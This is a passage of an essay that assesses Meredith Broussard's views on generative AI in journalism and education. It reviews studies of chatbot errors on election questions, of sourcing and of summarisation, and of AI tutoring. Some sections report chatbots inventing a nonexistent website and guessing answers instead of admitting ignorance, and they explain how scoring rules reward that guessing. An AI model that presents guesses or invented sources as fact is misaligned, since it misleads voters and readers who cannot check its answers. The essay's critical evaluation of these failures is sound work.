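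The method came from an earlier and much better documented study by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. Broussard sat on its advisory board and was one of its testers. On 25 January 2024, more than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists gathered at Columbia University to question five models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024), software sent each question to all five models at once, and teams of two to six people then checked the answers and voted on whether each was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased.

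The teams rated 130 answers to 26 questions. Majorities judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers judged inaccurate. Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and the other three more than 60% of the time.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) gives examples of the models' errors. None correctly answered that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at polling places. All five made mistakes about registering to vote in Nevada, and four left out that people can register on election day. When asked where to vote in a postcode in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no voting precinct in the country had that postcode.

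The figures for individual models are very uncertain. GPT-4's 19% error rate represents five answers out of 26. The questions weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 38%. The testers could also see which model had written each answer.

"Half the answers were inaccurate" does not mean that half the statements were false, either. One wrong telephone number could spoil an otherwise correct page. If each claim in an answer has a probability *e* of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

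1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If 5% of claims are false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with ten has a 40% chance. As this would predict, the study found that inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones. The stricter count is still the useful one for voters, because a single wrong deadline can keep someone from voting.

Meta called the results "meaningless" because the testers had used the interface for software developers instead of the public chatbots. Proof News therefore put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots in March. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Gemini sent people elsewhere for voting information, while ChatGPT and Claude stated the Texas rule more accurately than before. Claude also linked to a nonexistent website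 for Nevada voters. Meta's objection had some merit, but many apps rely on the developer interface, and their users may never know which model is answering.

The product can matter as much as the model. In *What's Up With ChatGPT?* (2024), Proof News reports trying five debunked rumours on several chatbots on the eve of the election and on election day. ChatGPT did not identify any of them as false. Microsoft's Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology, debunked four and declined to discuss the fifth. Models from the same company also differed. In tests around German state elections that year, AlgorithmWatch found about 30% of answers inaccurate for GPT-3.5 and about 14% for the newer GPT-4o. A rate of "more than half" therefore does not apply to LLMs in general.

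### Error rates since then

The 2024 figures on basic voting procedures are out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests using questions a voter might ask about registration, dates, postal voting and candidates. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers collected another 402 responses and found no errors.

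Google's result of zero is less impressive than it looks because, partway through the second round, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims to get wrong. ChatGPT did write answers, but 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses. The second round also covered only three states. Still, the drop from the 2024 error rates is much too large to dismiss.

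Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This result and the previous one can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because a registration deadline has one official answer, while questions about election news are often broader and invite longer replies. If each answer made ten claims, the formula above would give a 36% error rate with only about 4.4% of the claims false.

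Chatbots with access to search have become good at answering simple questions about very recent events. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them in February on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. The best exceeded 90% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about events the BBC had reported only hours earlier, which a system "frozen in time" could not do. Their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. Stanford HAI's article on the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), adds that accuracy was lowest in Hindi and dropped sharply if a question contained a slightly false premise.

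Large falsehoods may be easier for chatbots to spot than small ones. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions built on foreign propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims than the search engines, the older tool that a cautious person might use instead.

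Sourcing has improved less clearly, and Broussard's experience with the footnotes was fairly typical. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which eight AI search tools had to identify news articles and credit their publishers. They gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. The article dates the test to spring 2024, which can't be right, because one of the tools ran on Grok-3, released in February 2025.

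In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants handle news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of responses had a significant problem of some kind and 31% had problems with sources. A study for *The New York Times* in early 2026, cited by States United, found that Google's AI summaries cited sources that did not support their claims, at rates between 37% and 56% depending on the model. If an answer cites the wrong page, a reader who checks the citation can't confirm the answer, even if it is correct.

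### Guessing and consistency

When a model lacks a fact, it can output a guess or "I don't know." On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. Post-training that used this kind of scoring would encourage guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

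Current models differ widely in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly, one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions, while one with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and declines 38. Both give the same number of correct answers, but the second is far safer for someone who can't check them.

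Even on easy questions, the best models are not fully consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and slight rewording. The questions were harder for AI than everyday ones because the researchers built them from examples that some model had already failed. Nearly three-quarters of the errors came from misreading images. But Broussard's warning was about guarantees, and a model that answers a question correctly once may still get it wrong on another try.

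## What she thinks generative AI is good for in journalism and education

An unreliable tool can still be worth using if checking its output takes less time than doing the job by hand. Broussard's alternative to technochauvinism is to pick the right tool for the task, but she has been slow to name a task for which an LLM is the right tool.

### Useful for something

In June 2023 Broussard told The Markup that LLMs were an impressive scientific achievement and that everybody should learn about them, use them and not be scared of them. She also said they were "fun to use for the first 20 minutes". She was willing to believe they were useful for something, but did not yet know what. In March 2025 she said that putting chatbots into everything had not proved useful.

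These are separate doubts. If an LLM saves a reporter an hour of reading, that answers the first, but a banking app still may not need a chatbot.

Broussard also told The Markup that people had been promising transformation for the whole of the internet era, and that each new technology "is not going to change everything fundamentally". The internet is an awkward comparison for a journalist, because it was a large cause, though not the only one, of job losses at newspapers. Newspaper publishers lost over half their jobs between January 2001 and September 2016, according to a US government report listed in the bibliography of Broussard's thesis.

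### The Story Discovery Engine

Her best example of a computer helping a reporter is what she calls a Story Discovery Engine, software that arranges public data so a reporter can see where a story might be. The idea is older than ChatGPT. She built two, Stacked Up for the Philadelphia textbook story and Bailiwick for campaign finance.

Stacked Up began with the question of whether the city's public schools had the books their pupils needed for the state's standardised tests. Broussard then added the question of how much money each school would need to make up any shortage. In an invented example, 120 pupils need a reading book that costs $60, and the school's inventory lists 50 copies. Software like this can calculate a shortage of 70 books and a cost of $4,200, then do the same for every other school. It can't determine whether the school never bought the missing books or has them in a locked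 cupboard, so a reporter has to go and ask.

For Bailiwick, Broussard interviewed leading campaign-finance reporters about the stories they wrote most often. She listed the people and organisations that appear in such stories, matched each one to the relevant fields in several government datasets, and joined the datasets. During her talk at Stanford, an editor from a travel site opened Bailiwick on his laptop. By the end of the Q&A, he had found a story idea about politicians' travel expenses and assigned a writer to it.

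The design has a practical weakness. Bailiwick took a year to plan and build, covered one subject, and closed in mid-2017 when the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data feed. LLMs now write a lot of ordinary software, so they could make tools like this much cheaper to build and repair. This use would fit Broussard's rule well, but the thesis doesn't discuss it.

Broussard plans to use machine learning in cross-border investigations to see whether it can detect or predict large-scale corruption. The project will have the same problem she found in crime statistics, because the known cases of corruption are the ones somebody chose to investigate.

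A Pulitzer Prize-winning investigation has since used a similar division of labour. Krichel (2026), in *AI Is the Elephant in the Newsroom. How Are Journalists Reacting?*, describes how *The Wall Street Journal* used machine learning to analyse 41,000 of Elon Musk's interactions on X and map the change in his politics. Krichel points out that this was not generative AI.

### Twenty-five almost identical stories

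Broussard contrasts her engine with software that writes the story. She says that generative AI given 25 sets of similar-looking data will produce 25 almost identical stories. A human reporter given the same data will probably find an interesting angle on each, because of professional expertise and the surprises that turn up during reporting. She concludes that sameness is a major reason generative AI has not replaced journalists, since people ignore news that is always the same. Her other reason is that generative AI "generates untruths and journalism is a discipline of pursuing truth".

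Broussard's example is a prediction rather than an experiment, and it favors the reporter, who phones people and visits schools while the software gets only the spreadsheets. A reporter with nothing but 25 similar spreadsheets would also write some fairly similar stories. A fairer test would give both the same interview notes and ask readers to compare the results.

An experiment with fiction offers some support for her worry. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but the stories also resembled one another more. An editor who read only one of them would see the improvement but not the similarity.

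Some readers don't mind sameness. Broussard's 2018 book mentions that the Associated Press used bots for routine business and sports stories, where a familiar format helps people find the figure they want. In March 2026, Columbia Journalism Review reported that the local-news company Patch had a million subscribers to its AI newsletters, which it designed to build community rather than to be hard-nosed journalism. So her first reason applies much better to investigative reporters than to the people who used to compile lists of weekend events.

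### Untruths and omissions

Hilke Schellmann, who also teaches journalism at NYU, led a more careful test of summaries than Broussard's experiment with her own book. In Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), she explains that her team had four chatbots summarize transcripts and minutes from local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. The team used three prompts for summaries of about 200 words and three for summaries of about 500. It ran each prompt five times and compared the results with summaries written by people.

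All the chatbots except Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better short summaries than the human writers, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. ChatGPT-4o performed best, with less than 1% false facts. The simplest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document", produced the most accurate results.

The chatbots' long summaries were much worse than their short ones, with more hallucinations and only about half the facts in the human versions. People needed three to four hours to write each long summary and the chatbots took about a minute, so a reporter might still want a chatbot's summary for background. Some of the gap in facts is to be expected, because anyone who cuts a three-hour meeting to 500 words has to leave things out, and two people would not choose exactly the same facts. The article doesn't report how much two human summaries would have overlapped.

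Schellmann's team also tested five AI research tools by asking them to find papers related to four award-winning academic articles. Most of the tools found less than 6% of the works cited in the articles' literature reviews, and often found none. Scholars also disagree about what to cite, but the tools' results differed from one another, and most tools gave different results when the team tried again a few days later.

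These results are from August 2025, and newer models have replaced the chatbots, but they still show why Broussard's second reason is too general. On a short summary, false statements were a small problem that an ordinary fact-check could handle. On the longer ones, the bigger danger was that the chatbot would leave out a decision, which a reporter could not discover by checking each sentence of the summary.

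### What newsrooms do

Newsrooms have reached different conclusions. The press team at the journal *Science* ran published studies through ChatGPT Plus with three prompts, one modelled on its own press-release template, and decided not to use AI to write releases (The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, 2025). In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, the *Fortune* journalist Nick Lichtenberg defends his use of AI, saying journalists should dream of machines that quickly gather raw material for them to check. The article calls AI-generated writing "somewhat taboo".

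That taboo may do as much to keep journalists employed as the faults Broussard lists. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *How Journalists Can Make AI Work for Them* (2026), many reporters have passionately disagreed with managers who insist on AI's value, at outlets including the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* and the Associated Press. Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from people Broussard respects. Her thesis takes its definition of journalism's purpose from a book that Tom Rosenstiel co-wrote, and his new book, which Columbia Journalism Review discusses in *Should the press "run toward" AI?* (2026), urges news organisations to adopt AI enthusiastically.

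Publishers have also sometimes printed AI text that was false. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) recounts a workshop that opened with a list of recent failures: fake AI freelancers had fooled major outlets, reading lists had recommended books that don't exist, and newsrooms' own AI tools had invented quotes. Broussard gives a good reason why AI shouldn't replace journalists, but whether it does will also depend on what publishers are willing to print.

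### Reporting on the machines

Broussard sees a second job for journalists in investigating AI systems through their inputs and outputs. This is the external audit described earlier, with the results reported as a story. In her own investigations, she also reads the system's documentation and uses interviews to check her findings.

She credits Julia Angwin, who later founded The Markup and Proof News, with pioneering this work in the 2016 ProPublica investigation "Machine Bias". Angwin's team studied COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. They didn't have its formula, but they obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who weren't charged, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants.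 The company that makes COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica and the company were using two of the conflicting definitions of fairness, so the investigation established a pattern of errors but didn't settle whether the program was fair.

In her best-known experiment of this kind, Broussard ran her own mammograms through an open-source detection program after treatment for breast cancer. She already knew the images showed cancer, and the program detected it. She had expected something like a diagnosis based on her whole medical record, but the program circled an "area of concern" on a flat image and gave a score between zero and one. According to MIT Technology Review, her surgeon told her that AI had been unnecessary in her case because doctors could already read the images clearly.

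Broussard's experiment involved only one known cancer, so it can't show how often such a program misses tumours or raises false alarms. It was better at showing readers what the output looks like, which was largely its purpose. She writes in plain language and prefers domestic examples to *Star Trek* so that people who are anxious about math feel able to question a decision.

### Teaching students to test chatbots

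Broussard applied the same idea to teaching with the election test in her data-journalism class. She and three Proof News staff members designed two 3.5-hour class sessions. If all 26 participants attended both, the sessions account for 182 of the 320 hours, and the other 138 were for work outside the sessions.

Broussard calls the result an "innovative and expensive conclusion" and asks whether every computational journalism class could afford this, especially when universities rely heavily on adjuncts (part-time teachers on short contracts). She thinks chatbots hide the problem by making computational tools look free, when the features most useful to investigators cost money. As a comparison from professional work, she cites a ProPublica investigation that took several years and cost about a million dollars.

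Fifteen students at Arizona State University are learning to use ChatGPT for investigative reporting, with free licences from OpenAI. Broussard's students learned to report on the tool itself. A class could do both, but if it investigated OpenAI, it would have to tell its readers that the company had provided the licences for free.

Broussard's ideal doctorate in computational journalism would require spreadsheets, data visualisation, collecting and cleaning data, and basic programming in Python or R. Students would also take writing-intensive classes on the history of data journalism, the economics of investigations and writing with numbers, and then do a larger investigation of their own. She doesn't list a class on generative AI, but her students would learn most of what they need to test a chatbot and could check code that an LLM had written for them.

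### Predicted grades and algorithms in schools

Much of what Broussard has said about AI in education is about prediction, not generative AI. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which awards a secondary-school diploma, used an algorithm to assign grades. The NYU profile lists her *New York Times* essay from that September, "When Algorithms Give Real Students Imaginary Grades". In her thesis she says the system was biased and that lower-income students lost college places or credit because of it.

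Broussard would dislike predicted grades even if they were accurate. She told MIT Technology Review that predicting grades is "the opposite" of what she wants in her classroom, because she wants to believe that students can change. This objection doesn't apply to a chatbot that explains fractions, since it can do that without predicting a student's final grade.

Her thesis also describes a project with Data & Society, a research group, on school algorithms that target historically marginalised groups. She was interviewing educators and evaluating one algorithm against the 2023 US executive order on AI, to develop standard criteria for reviewing others. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, three months before the date on the thesis. The criteria could still be useful to a school district, but they would no longer be based on current federal policy. No results from the project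 appear to be public.

### Students and ChatGPT

Broussard does not appear to have said publicly whether students should use ChatGPT for their work. When Undark asked about a professor who wonders whether a student wrote an essay, she answered by talking about the biased pictures of CEOs. She has advised everybody to use LLMs, which presumably includes students, but without saying what for.

In the thesis, Broussard assesses AI feedback as a writing teacher. NotebookLM suggested that her book should name its target audience and that a summary should state the book's overall purpose. She replied that writers of literary nonfiction don't name their audience, and that children learn to state a book's purpose in about second grade. Such advice might help a struggling beginner, but it would push a good student towards a duller essay.

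Clay Shirky, the NYU vice provost responsible for AI in education, used to encourage "engaged" uses such as exploring ideas and getting feedback. Fortune (2025) reports that he gave this up because students kept using AI to write papers and skip the reading, and that he now favours work done in class. In the Reuters Institute's *Plagiarism, fake quotes and new opportunities*, six journalism professors from six countries say that their students use AI for various tasks and that some students rely on it to write assignments. But a journalism teacher writing for Poynter (2026), who regularly uses Claude to find sources and brainstorm interview questions, was surprised to find the five students in his ethics seminar at least as sceptical of AI as he was.

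In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with their usual books and notes, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or a GPT-4 tutor that had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints rather than answers. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

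| Group | Practice grades compared with books and notes | Exam grades compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both tools greatly improved practice grades, but the exam showed that pupils with the ordinary chatbot had learned less, and that those with the tutor had learned no more than pupils with books. This supports Shirky's case for having students work in class, since AI can make homework look better while the student learns less.

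In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more with an AI tutor than in class. For one lesson, half the students worked at home with the tutor while the others attended a class built around group problem-solving, and for the next lesson they swapped. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, while the class lasted an hour. The instructors had written the solutions into the tutor's prompts, which made it less likely to make things up, and told it to take students through one step at a time.

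The students took the tests right after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered a month later. The tests also measured physics, not what Broussard values most about a classroom, which is being with "other people who have different life experiences". Even so, a well-designed tutor taught two topics better than a good class did, while an ordinary chatbot left pupils worse off than their textbooks did. Her rule about choosing the right tool fits both results, if people judge the tool by what students can do without it.
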